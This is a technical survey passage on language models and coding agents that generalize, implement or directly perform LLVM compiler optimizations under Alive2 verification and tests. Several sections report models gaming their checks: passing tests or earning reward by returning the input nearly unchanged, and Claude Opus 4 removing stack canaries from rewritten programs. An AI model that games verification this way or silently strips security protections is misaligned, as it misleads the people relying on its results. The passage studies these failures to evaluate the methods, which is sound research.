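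Mukherjee and Regehr tried Hydra on 40 missed optimizations from LLVM's issue tracker, and it fully generalized 30. They also found that general rules applied more often than specific ones. In the integer programs of SPEC CPU 2017, the ten most used rewrites from Souper applied 18,695 times in total, while the ten most used rules that Hydra derived from Souper's output applied 442,860 times.

### LPG's four stages

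LPG, the system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, prompts a language model for the generalizations that Hydra searches for. It works in four stages.

1. **Constants.** The model replaces numbers with symbols and proposes the formulas and preconditions that connect them. In the XOR example, 173, 94 and 57 become C₁, C₂ and C₃, and 53 becomes (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃.
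2. **Structure.** The model replaces part of the expression with a new variable and states what the rule needs to know about it. The XOR example has nothing to replace, because x can already stand for any expression. But take a rewrite that tests whether 0 − (x & 127) is negative by testing whether x & 127 is nonzero. It doesn't matter how the program computed x & 127, only that the value lies between 0 and 127. A variable V with that range can take its place.
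3. **Constraints.** LPG tries to remove each precondition, has the model propose weaker versions of those it can't remove, and tries to drop flags such as `nsw`.
4. **Widths.** LPG tries the rule on other integer widths, or on other precisions for floating-point numbers.

After a syntax check, each candidate must pass Alive2, and `llvm-mca` must estimate fewer micro-operations for the right side than the left on an x86-64 processor. When a candidate fails in the first stage, the model receives the error message or counterexample and tries again. The later stages give the model no such feedback.

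LPG also uses Alive2 to check that a weaker precondition is actually weaker. It writes each precondition into the left side of the rule as an assumption, so any input that violates the precondition causes undefined behaviour. The version with the weaker precondition is defined on more inputs, so it should refine the version with the stronger one, but not the other way round.

### Which constants and widths the proofs cover

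With symbolic constants, an Alive2 proof covers every value of those constants that satisfies the precondition, but only at the bit widths in the query. If Alive2 times out, LPG halves all widths above one bit, for example from 16 to 8, and tries again. Floating-point types shrink from double to single to half precision. A rule that passes only after shrinking is proven only for the smaller types.

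The width stage is stricter. LPG admits a rule to it only if the rule contains no instruction that changes an integer's width and no literal constants except 0, 1 and −1. The paper's main worked example seems to break this restriction, since its final rule contains a sign extension. LPG then fills in every width up to 64 bits and runs Alive2 on each. If only some widths pass, the model proposes a condition on the width, and every width that meets the condition must pass. For floating-point rules, LPG checks half, single and double precision.

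The XOR rule satisfies both restrictions, because all its numbers have become symbols. A complete check would cover every x, C₁, C₂ and C₃ at each width from 1 to 64. It would not cover 128-bit integers, which LLVM also supports. Proving the rule for all widths at once needs a different method. The last stage extended 78 of the 90 rules that LPG produced in its evaluation to more widths or precisions. The other 12 kept the ones they already had.

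The evaluation used 102 missed optimizations from LLVM's issue tracker, including Hydra's 40, and the model was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Examples | Total | LPG | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, from Hydra's evaluation | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Integer, newer | 41 | 38 | 12 |
| Floating-point | 16 | 12 | not supported |
| Memory | 5 | 4 | not supported |
| All | 102 | 90 | 35 |

A success here is a verified rule that covers more than the original example, though possibly less than a developer would want. LPG succeeded on 74 of the 81 integer examples, including all 35 on which Hydra succeeded. LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 of those 35 cases, and Hydra's in two. The newer examples all postdate the model's training cut-off, so the model can't have memorized LLVM's fixes for them.

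The comparison probably understates what Hydra can do. In LPG's evaluation, Hydra's public code succeeded on 23 of 40 examples, while Mukherjee and Regehr had reported 30 successes on the same set. For example, the test (16 & (2 << x)) ≠ 0 is true only if x = 3. In the new run, Hydra generalized the 16 and the 2 but kept the answer 3, so the rule applied only if one constant was eight times the other. The rule in the Hydra paper allows any ratio that is a power of two and computes the answer from it. Even with 30 successes, Hydra's total would be 42 of 81, still far behind LPG.

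LPG failed on a larger share of the floating-point examples (4 of 16) than of the integer ones (7 of 81). Details such as signed zeros, rounding and NaN can make a plausible floating-point rule wrong. In one case, the result was inconclusive because Alive2 didn't support the operations. LPG's developers posted one of its rules on an LLVM issue where a maintainer had written "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." A maintainer confirmed that LPG's rule was correct and general.

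### From the rule to C++

Hydra can also write the C++ for a rule. For the rule that turns an unsigned division by a power of two into a right shift, the generated code checks that an instruction is a division by a constant and that the constant is a power of two, then creates the shift. Hydra can't generate C++ for about a quarter of the rules it derived from Souper's output, because LLVM has no way to check their preconditions, such as whether a = b·c for three arbitrary variables.

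Alive2 proves the rule but does not check this C++ code, so it would miss a mistake in the translation. To look for such mistakes, Mukherjee and Regehr replaced InstCombine with 196 generated rules and compiled the SPEC integer programs. The rules applied 450,493 times, and the programs still produced the expected results. This is good evidence, but the test could miss mistakes that these programs don't trigger. The programs also ran about as fast as with InstCombine, except for one video encoder that depended on special treatment of the library function `abs`.

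LLVM's own rules exist mostly as handwritten C++. *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting the rules from that code to make them easier to verify and maintain.

A developer who implements the rule by hand has to decide details it leaves open, such as which operand orders to recognise, which flags to require, and where to place the rule among existing ones. It also matters whether other code uses an intermediate result, because replacing two instructions with one doesn't reduce the instruction count if the program still needs the first. Once LLVM adopts a patch, it applies the new code to users' programs without running Alive2 on the results.

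### Coding agents as compiler developers

*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* presents PeepholeBench, which measures how well agents write this code. It consists of 19 InstCombine patches that LLVM merged after 1 September 2025 to resolve 21 reported issues. For each patch, an agent received LLVM's source code from just before the fix, the text of the issue, excerpts from the contributor guide and, where available, an example pair. Each agent had three attempts at each task, each lasting up to two hours.

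The benchmark checks the results with 270 tests from the original patches and 18,673 mutated versions of them. The mutations change constants, widths and flags, swap one operation for a related one, or add a second use of an intermediate result. Alive2 checks whether the compiler's output refines its input, and `llvm-mca` estimates how fast the code runs on x86-64. An output is valid if it passes Alive2 and its estimated speed isn't clearly worse than the input's. It is profitable if it is estimated to run faster than the unpatched compiler's output. The benchmark leaves out inconclusive results, as well as patches for which more than a tenth of the tests were inconclusive, so its figures describe optimizations that Alive2 handles well.

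| Author of the patches | Valid | Profitable | Tasks with an incorrect transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM's developers | 98.4% | 16.4% | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% | 0 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% | 7 of 19 |

The last column counts tasks in which at least one of the three attempts changed the meaning of at least one test program. It matters more than the first column because code that the compiler leaves unchanged also counts as valid, and the new rules did not apply to most of the mutated tests. All but one of the invalid outputs from the developers' patches were correct but slower. In the other, InstCombine did not reach a final version.

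Sonnet 4.6 made no incorrect transformations, but its patches improved only a little over half as many tests as the developers' did. Gemini 3 Flash matched the developers on profitability but got four tasks wrong. Depending on the model, 19% to 28% of attempts met the strictest measure, which required a patch to be valid on every mutated test and never produce less efficient code than the developers' patch. Stronger models have come out since, so these results are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what agents can do now.

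The most common failure was a rule that was too narrow. One issue was about shifting 4 right by x and keeping only the lowest bit, which gives 1 exactly when x is 2. The developers' patch covers every power of two, as well as constants such as 15, whose lowest bits are all ones. For 15, the result is 1 exactly when x is less than 4. An agent using GPT-5.4 or its mini version covered only powers of two, and only one of the two kinds of right shift.

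Incorrect transformations often came from a missing condition. Suppose a rule turns an unsigned comparison with the `samesign` flag into a signed one. This is correct because the flag guarantees that both operands have the same sign. If the C++ code doesn't check for the flag, the compiler will also rewrite ordinary comparisons and produce wrong code, even though the instance and the rule are both correct. For example, −1 < 1 is true as a signed comparison but false as an unsigned one, where −1 stands for the largest possible number.

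An agent's patch can also hang the compiler even when every rewrite is correct. One patch took a pointer calculation with two offsets and added the offsets together first, without checking whether other code used the intermediate pointer. An existing LLVM rule then split the sum into two steps again, the new rule merged them again, and the cycle never ended. A validator that checks one rewrite at a time can't detect this.

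### Why matching text is a poor test

LLVM's own tests check for expected text, so they may reject `add %b, %a` where the developer expected `add %a, %b`. They can also reject better code. One of the 19 patches replaces the sum of N equal vector elements x with the product N·x. One test sums eight equal one-bit elements. One-bit arithmetic wraps modulo 2, so 8·x is always 0, and the agents' patches made the function return 0 directly. With the developers' patch, an older rule ran first and produced instructions that count the one-bits. The test checks for those instructions, so the agents' patches failed it. Alive2 accepted the agents' version, and `llvm-mca` rated it as more efficient. The benchmark's developers then proposed running the new rule first in LLVM too, and LLVM merged the change.

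Text tests miss problems too. Another patch simplifies "v < 0.01 or v < 1.99" to "v < 1.99". All three of Sonnet 4.6's attempts passed the original tests. In a mutated test, the program also used the result of the second comparison elsewhere. The developers' patch reused that result, while Sonnet's code computed the comparison again.

Alive2 alone can't replace the text tests, because it would accept a patch that never optimizes anything. A cost estimate also has to show that the code improved, and estimates from `llvm-mca` can be misleading. In one case, two multiplications differed only in the order of their operands, but one order produced an extra machine instruction. This made the agent's patch look worse for a reason that had little to do with its rule.

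### Writing the rule that developers had in mind

Guan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations*, examined more closely how well agents' patches generalize. They gave agents 43 LLVM issues and required each patch to pass Alive2 and `llvm-mca` on the reported example. Agents also received failures in LLVM's text tests as advice, but these failures did not disqualify a patch. Guan and colleagues then compared each patch with the developers' own, using the developers' tests, random mutations and programs that a language model wrote to expose differences.

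| Model | Same scope | Broader | Narrower | Partial overlap | No working patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 11 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 17 |

GPT-5.5 fixed the reported example in 32 of the 43 cases, but only 24 of those patches covered everything the developers' tests covered. The comparison counts only rewrites that Alive2 accepts, so it doesn't show how many of the patches would also miscompile something.

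Telling the agents to handle more general patterns did not help. The number of patches with at least the developers' scope stayed at 24 for GPT-5.5 and fell for the other three models, for example from 18 to 15 for DeepSeek. Showing the agents examples worked better. Guan and colleagues collected 869 earlier LLVM patches and gave the agents the three most similar to each task. The number of patches that matched the developers' scope then rose from 18 to 22 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 13 for Kimi. A summary of what the old patches had in common also helped most models. The gains are small, and each figure comes from a single run per issue, so some of them may be due to chance.

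One case shows how an earlier patch can help as an example. An issue reported that the comparison a < 5 is unnecessary if the program also checks (a & −2) = 2, which already limits a to 2 or 3. DeepSeek's first patch removed the unnecessary comparison but failed three of the developers' five tests. One of the failed tests used a < 3 instead, which leaves 2 as the only possible value, so the whole condition should become a = 2. When instructed to generalize, the agent accepted more kinds of masks but still failed three tests. When shown an old patch that treated a masked comparison as a range, the agent converted both comparisons to ranges and used LLVM's existing code to intersect them, and this patch passed all five tests.

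## Can a model do the optimizing itself if every output is checked?

An agent that writes a new InstCombine rule has to get the general case right, because LLVM will apply the rule to programs that nobody has checked. A model could instead do the optimizing itself. The compiler gives the model a whole function, the model returns a rewritten one, and the compiler keeps the original unless a validator proves that the new version refines it. Each rewrite has to be correct only for that function, so the model doesn't have to generalize an example into a rule. But every function needs a run of the model and a proof, and that work is wasted if the new code is wrong, too hard to prove correct, or no faster than the original.

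### Matching text and passing tests

Early systems relied on weaker checks. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) describes models that Meta trained to predict LLVM's output from some code and a list of optimization passes. On 500 prompts with random pass lists, 95.6% of the 13-billion-parameter model's output compiled, and 20% matched LLVM's exactly. The share that was correct could lie anywhere between those figures, because code that compiles may compute the wrong thing, and code that differs from LLVM's may still be correct.

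*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses tests to check a model's rewrites of x86-64 assembly that GCC has already optimized at `-O3`. The 8,072 programs come from programming competitions, average 130 lines of assembly and contain loops. Wei and colleagues settled for tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle such complicated control flow.

Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score, called a reward, for each answer and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. A program that failed any test scored 0. One that passed them all scored its speedup over GCC's code, so a program that ran 1.5 times as fast scored 1.5. On 200 programs held back from training, the share that passed all tests rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46.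 When the model's code failed or ran slower than GCC's, they kept GCC's code and counted the speedup as 1.

The untrained model passed the tests on 61.4% of the programs but achieved no speedup on about three quarters of all the programs. On at least a third of them, its code passed the tests but was no faster, and the easiest way to write such code is to return the input more or less unchanged. The trained model also depended heavily on having GCC's assembly as input. When it received only the C source, none of its output compiled.

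The tests exercised 96.2% of the lines in these programs and 87.3% of the branches, but tests can detect only wrong answers. Wei and colleagues also sorted the changes that Claude Opus 4 had made to the same programs into nine categories. One was the removal of stack canaries, values that a compiler places on the stack so that the program can detect a buffer overflow and stop. Without them, a program still gives the right answer on ordinary input. Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented their removal either, because a buffer overflow is undefined behaviour in C, and a validator that took the C source as its standard would allow the program to do anything after an overflow.

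### Loops that had passed their tests

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) measured how many wrong rewrites pass testing. They had GPT-4 vectorize 149 C loops from a standard benchmark, using processor instructions that handle eight 32-bit integers at a time. In one loop, iteration `i` multiplies `a[i]` by `c[i]`, then adds the product of `a[i+1]` and `d[i]` to `b[i]`.

GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler did not vectorize this loop. Each iteration reads `a[i+1]` just before the next one overwrites it, so a vectorized loop that stored eight new elements of `a` before reading the old ones would use the wrong values. GPT-4's version loaded the eight old values before storing anything. It ran about twice as fast as the code from Intel's compiler and about eight times as fast as GCC's.

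To test a rewrite, Taneja and colleagues filled the arrays with random numbers, ran the original and rewritten loops, and compared the results. GPT-4 produced a passing rewrite for 72 loops on the first attempt and for 125 with up to 100 attempts. The researchers compiled those 125 rewrites to LLVM IR and ran Alive2 on them. Alive2 alone left most of them undecided, so the researchers simplified the problem in two steps. First, they unrolled the original loop in C, which let them leave out most of its exit tests. Second, for loops with independent iterations, they compared the arrays one element at a time.

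| Method | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Original unrolled in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 125 | 57 | 37 | 31 |

Alive2 refuted 30% of the rewrites that had passed the tests. In one case, the original loop reads `c[i]` only if `b[i]` is not positive, while GPT-4's version loads eight elements of `c` every time. That can trigger undefined behaviour where the original would not, and a test run may not reveal it.

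For 57 loops, or 38.2% of the benchmark, one selected attempt out of as many as 100 passed both the tests and the proof. Later papers sometimes misreport the 38.2% as the share of GPT-4's attempts that were correct.

In their proofs, Taneja and colleagues also assumed that different arrays never overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width, and they checked a single pass through the vectorized loop. The first assumption is necessary even for a loop as simple as `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `b` begins one element before `a` in memory, `b[i]` is the same location as `a[i-1]`, so each iteration depends on the result of the one before and the program can't run eight at once. A compiler that used these rewrites would have to test for overlap and leftover iterations at run time and keep the original loop for those cases.

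### Training on Alive2's verdicts

Taneja and colleagues used Alive2 only after GPT-4 had finished. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues also used Alive2 to train the model. They wanted a language model to perform InstCombine's optimizations on whole functions, and they started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters.

Their training method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several versions of the same function, and training makes it more likely to write versions like those that scored best within the group. This works badly if almost every version is wrong, because there is then little to choose between them. Fang and colleagues therefore trained in three stages, which produced four models:

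1. Model Zero is the result of applying GRPO directly to Qwen. It was a poor optimizer, but Fang and colleagues collected the wrong versions that it produced during training, together with Alive2's error messages.
2. The warm-up model learned by imitating worked examples. Some go straight from the original function to InstCombine's output. Others show one of the collected wrong versions, then Alive2's message, then InstCombine's output.
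3. Model-Correctness received more GRPO training, starting from the warm-up model. It makes an attempt, predicts how Alive2 would respond, and then gives a final answer.
4. Model-Latency, the final model, continued from there with a reward for speed. It gives its answer directly, without writing out predictions.

The second and third of these models belong to the same stage. For Model-Correctness, the reward for the final answer was

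r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to InstCombine's output. Otherwise each of them is 0. The last term, b, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar the answer's text is to InstCombine's output. Three answers in the right format show how the terms combine, with b chosen for illustration in the second and third:

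| Answer | a | m | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to InstCombine's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Proved, but different | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| Wrong by one small detail | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 + 0 + 0.95 = 1.95 |

Every proved answer earns at least 2, and a wrong answer earns less than 2 however closely it resembles the right one. When all the model's versions are wrong, the similarity term still provides some guidance, because versions closer to the right answer score higher.

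However, an unchanged copy of the input also counts as proved. If its similarity to InstCombine's output is 0.5, it scores 2.5, more than any failed attempt at optimization. Only the terms m and b, which both depend on InstCombine's output, can make a changed program score higher than the copy.

Model-Correctness received a second reward for predicting Alive2's verdict on its first attempt. If the prediction and the verdict were both "correct", the reward was 1. If both were "wrong", the reward was 0.5 plus half the similarity between the predicted error message and the real one. If they didn't match, the reward was 0. The model could therefore be rewarded for recognizing its mistakes even while it was still making many.

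The reward for Model-Latency no longer compares the answer with InstCombine's. Let u be the estimated running time of the original function divided by that of the new one. The reward is 0 if Alive2 does not prove the new function correct or if u is at most 1. Otherwise it is

(min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1)))^γ.

U is the speedup at which the reward stops growing. Fang and colleagues chose U so that InstCombine's speedup was at most U on 80% of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large speedups over small ones. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, a speedup of 1.5 gets a reward of 0.06, a speedup of 2 gets 0.25, and a speedup of 3 or more gets 1. A copy has u = 1 and gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

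### Correct because unchanged

Fang and colleagues tested the models on 4,386 functions.

| Alive2's verdict | Base Qwen | Model-Correctness | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 3,210 | 3,926 | 3,940 |
| – of these, copies of the input | 2,490 | 59 | 67 |
| – of these, changed | 720 | 3,867 | 3,873 |
| Wrong | 185 | 227 | 237 |
| Invalid IR | 927 | 161 | 132 |
| Inconclusive | 64 | 72 | 66 |

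(The figures for Model-Latency add up to 4,375, and the paper does not account for the other 11 functions.)

The base model was small and had no special training. Alive2 proved 73.2% of its answers correct, but 56.8% of all its answers were copies of the input. A copy always passes a sound validator, because any code refines itself, but it was never the best answer here, since InstCombine could improve every function in the test set. Only 16.4% of answers were both correct and different from the input, and only 1.2% were faster by the estimate that Fang and colleagues used.

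Alive2 proved 89.9% of Model-Latency's answers correct, and 1.5% of its answers were copies. The share of answers that were both proved and changed thus rose from 16.4% to about 88%, a far larger improvement than the rise in proved answers from 73.2% to 89.9%. The plain correctness rate is even more misleading for Model Zero. Alive2 proved only 50.1% of its answers, fewer than for the base model, but they made the functions faster on average because Model Zero tried to optimize them.

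The validator was still necessary after training. Model-Latency returned valid code with the wrong behaviour for 237 functions, compared with 185 for the base model, which had changed far fewer functions. A compiler that used Model-Latency's output without checking it would have miscompiled about one function in 19.

When the proof failed for a function, Fang and colleagues kept the unoptimized version. With this fallback, Model-Latency achieved an average speedup of 2.30 over unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 for InstCombine. Its version was faster than InstCombine's for 20.1% of the functions, slower for 22.6%, and equally fast for the rest. A compiler that ran both and kept the faster result would gain 17% over InstCombine alone.

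Model-Latency's code was also correct more often and ran faster than code from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Fang and colleagues had trained to imitate InstCombine on the same data. The larger model had no reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning mattered more than size on this task.

### How hard was the test?

InstCombine is only one of LLVM's passes, so a model that matches it does not necessarily match LLVM. In one example, a function stores 0 in both halves of a small structure and returns the whole structure as a 64-bit integer. Model-Latency reduced the function to "return 0", while InstCombine left the memory operations in place. But LLVM removes needless memory operations mainly in other passes. Fang and colleagues note that some of their model's improvements resemble what those passes do, and an ordinary optimized build runs them too. At least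 part of the 20.1% therefore consists of improvements that LLVM would have made anyway.

The model sometimes lost to InstCombine on easy arithmetic. InstCombine reduced one function to the constant −159, while the model left seven instructions that compute −159 from other constants, perhaps because it had lost rewards during training when it got sums wrong.

The functions were also short, at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and came from the test suites of GCC and LLVM rather than from applications. More importantly, Fang and colleagues trained and tested the model only on functions for which Alive2 could prove InstCombine's own output correct. This kept bad examples out of the training data, since Alive2 quite often refutes InstCombine's output, but it also limited the test to functions that Alive2 was known to handle.

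This probably explains why only 1.5% of the verdicts were inconclusive. In the 2021 run on five ordinary C programs, Alive2 proved only about 22% of LLVM's changes correct. Those changes came from all of LLVM's passes, and Alive2 has improved since, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the compiler would have to keep the original function much more often on ordinary programs than in this test.

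The speedups are estimates, too. Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's cost figures for all the instructions in a function on a 64-bit Arm processor. The sum counts an instruction in a loop once, however many times it runs, and ignores the processor's ability to work on several instructions at once. They argue that this is good enough for peephole optimizations. However, the model was rewarded during training for lowering the same estimate, so a measurement on a real processor would have been a more independent test.

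The comparison with InstCombine also leaves out the time needed to run the model. According to Fang and colleagues, evaluating Model-Latency on the full test set takes 9 to 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card, or 7 to 10 seconds per function. InstCombine takes a tiny fraction of a second. The method therefore makes sense only for functions that a program runs very often.

### Larger models and a harder baseline

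LLVM's `-O3` level, which runs the full series of optimization passes, is much harder to beat than InstCombine. For *IR-OptSet*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected 170,000 samples of LLVM IR from open-source projects and trained three language models on them to write optimized code. One model produced faster code than `-O3` in 64 test cases. A model can therefore sometimes beat the whole compiler, but this result doesn't show how often it would on ordinary code.

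In *Beyond Pass-by-Pass Optimization*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared larger models on 200 programs from this collection. In their own system, IntOpt, a model with 13 billion parameters first drafts a plan in plain English, such as swapping two nested loops and then vectorizing the inner one. GPT-5 revises the plan using LLVM's analyses of the program, then writes the new code. The other models received the program and returned optimized code directly.

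When Alive2 could not decide, Qiu and colleagues ran both versions on automatically generated inputs and accepted the new code if the outputs matched. They counted wrong code as a speedup of 0, so some average speedups are below 1.

| System | Proved by Alive2 | Proved or passed tests | Average speedup over unoptimized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 83.5% | 1.057 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.0% | 61.0% | 0.721 |
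| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.0% | 59.0% | 0.719 |
| LLM Compiler 13B, with further training | 61.5% | 64.5% | 0.757 |
| IntOpt | 71.0% | 90.5% | 2.660 |

A compiler that keeps the original code when a check fails would do better than these averages, because a failure would count as 1 instead of 0. This would raise the average to about 1.22 for GPT-5 and about 1.11 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

IntOpt's average speedup depends largely on one program, which became 288 times as fast. The program calculates how many chocolates a customer gets if a certain number of wrappers can be traded for another chocolate. The original trades in wrappers one round at a time in a loop, and IntOpt replaced the loop with a formula. Without this program, the average would be about 1.23. Compared with `-O3`, IntOpt's code was faster for 37 programs, equally fast for 105, and slower or wrong for 58.

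A compiler that requires proof would have to discard 39 of IntOpt's 181 accepted rewrites, because they passed tests but were not proven correct. When only proven rewrites are counted, GPT-5 without any planning did slightly better than IntOpt. As in Fang and colleagues' study, the choice of programs made proofs easier, because Qiu and colleagues kept only those for which Alive2 could verify LLVM's own `-O3` output.

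*CIRBench*, by Yang, Ding and colleagues, tested six models on 800 tasks that involved analysing, repairing or rewriting LLVM IR. Here too, the best result was much faster than the compiler's, at 4.96 times the speed of `-O3` code, but the models' median performance was below the compiler's.

A system can pass every check and still be a bad optimizer. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a version of Code Llama to imitate Wyvern, a tool that delays the computation of a function's argument until the function needs it. Whenever Alive2 rejected a rewrite, the model received the error message and tried again. Nineteen programs failed at first, 17 of them only because of syntax errors, and all 19 passed within nine rounds. But on average the resulting programs took almost twice as long to run as Wyvern's, and only 9.8% were faster. The model had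 delayed fewer computations than Wyvern and so missed many of the gains.

Singh and colleagues report no correctness violations, but they don't report how many checks were inconclusive. That number matters here because delaying a computation means moving it into a new function and calling it later, and Alive2 does not handle optimizations across functions.

The largest gains may lie outside LLVM IR. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite C source, LLVM IR and assembly, and checked the results only with tests. In a sample of 100 programs, rewriting only the IR made them 1.04 times as fast as Clang's `-O3` code on average, while rewriting only the source made them 1.18 times as fast. The full system, which could work at all three levels, averaged 1.25, but that would fall to about 1.16 without one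 program that became 1,384 times as fast. The model was also more reliable on source code, where 53.5% of its rewrites passed the tests, compared with 45.4% for IR.

Jiang and colleagues also worked at the source level. With five attempts per program, their strongest model sped up 93.3% of their preselected programs by at least 5%.

At the source level, a model can change the algorithm or the way a program uses memory. One change in the program with the 1,384-fold speedup, for example, was to allocate a whole grid at once instead of row by row. A compiler can still run Alive2 on such rewrites by compiling both versions to IR, as Taneja and colleagues did with their loops. But even on those short loops, Alive2 alone left 82 of 125 rewrites undecided.

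## Which wrong outputs can a bounded check accept?

Taneja and colleagues obtained proofs for 57 of GPT-4's vectorized loops and no verdict for 31. A proof about a loop is usually weaker than a proof about code without loops, because Alive2 considers only the inputs for which the loop finishes within the unrolling bound. Apart from a counterexample, a check can therefore end in three ways:

| Outcome | What it establishes | Typical case |
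|---|---|---|
| Proof for all executions | The target refines the source for every input | A peephole rewrite without loops |
| Proof within bounds | The target refines the source for inputs that stay within the bounds | A loop that Alive2 unrolled four times |
| No verdict | Nothing | The solver ran out of time |

Alive2 prints the same message, that the transformation "seems to be correct", for both kinds of proof. To tell them apart, a user has to work out from the code whether any loop can run past the bound.

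### A loop that counts to n

Here the source counts up to n and returns the result, while the target returns only the lowest two bits of n:

```
unsigned src(unsigned n) {
  unsigned i = 0;
  while (i < n) i++;
  return i;
}

unsigned tgt(unsigned n) {
  return n & 3;
}
```

| n | Iterations | Source | Target | Covered by a bound of three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
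| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | no |

A check that covers up to three iterations accepts this target because the two functions agree on every input within that bound. If n has 32 bits, the check covers 4 of about 4.3 billion inputs, and the target is wrong for all the others.

A bound of four is enough to find the counterexample n = 4. But n & 7 passes at that bound, and n & 1023 passes at any bound up to 1,023. For every bound a solver could realistically handle, some wrong target of this form passes.

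Alive2 detects the problem only when no input stays within the bound. Its first query tests whether the preconditions are always false, and one of them is that no loop exceeds the bound. If the source always counted to at least 10, no input would satisfy that precondition at a bound of three, and the query would detect this. In the example, the inputs from 0 to 3 satisfy it, so Alive2 goes on to prove the target correct for those four inputs.

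Some tools can check whether the bound was large enough. CBMC, which looks for errors in C programs, also unrolls loops. *CBMC* (2023) describes how the tool can add an "unwinding assertion", a claim that no execution needs another iteration, and try to prove it. In the counting example, this claim would fail for n = 4, and the user would learn that the result holds only within the bound. According to Diffblue's *CProver manual*, CBMC also prints a warning if a user limits the unrolling of particular loops without turning these assertions on. Alive2 assumes that no execution needs another iteration and never tries to prove it.

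### What larger bounds and longer timeouts buy

A larger bound can expose more wrong outputs, but it makes code with nested loops grow quickly. *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which the inner loop updates an array and an edit restricts the update to the first two elements. Alive2 wrongly accepts the edit unless it checks the inner loop's third iteration. Alive2 normally applies one bound to all loops, so a bound of three makes nine copies of the inner loop's body. Three copies would be enough, because the error appears in the first iteration of the outer loop.

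Jelvani and colleagues therefore changed Alive2 to accept a separate bound for each loop, and wrote a program that searches the combinations of bounds. If one combination passes, the search can skip all smaller ones, since the larger check includes them. If a combination times out, the search skips all larger ones.

On a benchmark function with three nested loops, Alive2 timed out whenever all three loops shared a bound above 10. With a separate bound for each loop, it could verify the function for 15, 15 and 6 iterations, and for 15, 2 and 15. A shared bound of 15 would have required 3,375 copies of the innermost body. Separate bounds extended coverage for 22 of 119 functions in a benchmark for vectorizing compilers, but for only 4 of 86 functions from an audio encoder and 5 of 56 from SQLite. They made no difference in the compression programs bzip2 and gzip, mainly because the checks timed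 out whatever the bounds were.

Giving the solver more time doesn't help much either. In 2021, Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on five C programs with timeouts from one second to five minutes per solver call. Alive2's running time grew roughly in proportion to the timeout, but the number of verdicts levelled off at about one minute. Going from one minute to five added less than 5% to the number of proofs and less than 17% to the 84 refutations found at one minute, which is at most 14 more.

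A more recent experiment by Liao and colleagues shows a similar difference between proofs and refutations. They collected 30 loop-free rewrites, half of them correct, that are hard for Alive2 to prove or refute within its standard ten seconds. With two hours for each, Alive2 refuted 14 of the 15 wrong ones but proved only 5 of the 15 correct ones. Proofs are harder because they must rule out every counterexample, while a refutation needs only one. One of the unproved rewrites replaces the test (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true" for unsigned 32-bit integers. This is correct because integer division rounds down, but solvers turn multiplication and division into large circuits of single-bit operations, in which the algebraic relationship is no longer explicit.

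### Integer widths

Even for code without loops, a proof at one integer width may not hold at another. For example, replacing x + x with x << 1, a left shift by one, is correct for 32-bit integers but not for one-bit integers. With one bit, x + x always wraps to 0, but the shift amount equals the integer's width, so the shift returns poison in LLVM. Lopes and colleagues warned LLVM developers in a 2019 talk that a rewrite that is correct for 32 bits may be wrong for one.

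A check on narrower integers can also accept a wrong output. Replacing x & 255 with x is correct for 8-bit integers but wrong for 32-bit ones. LLVM's contributor guide suggests narrowing the integers to avoid a timeout, and a developer who does so could miss this kind of error.

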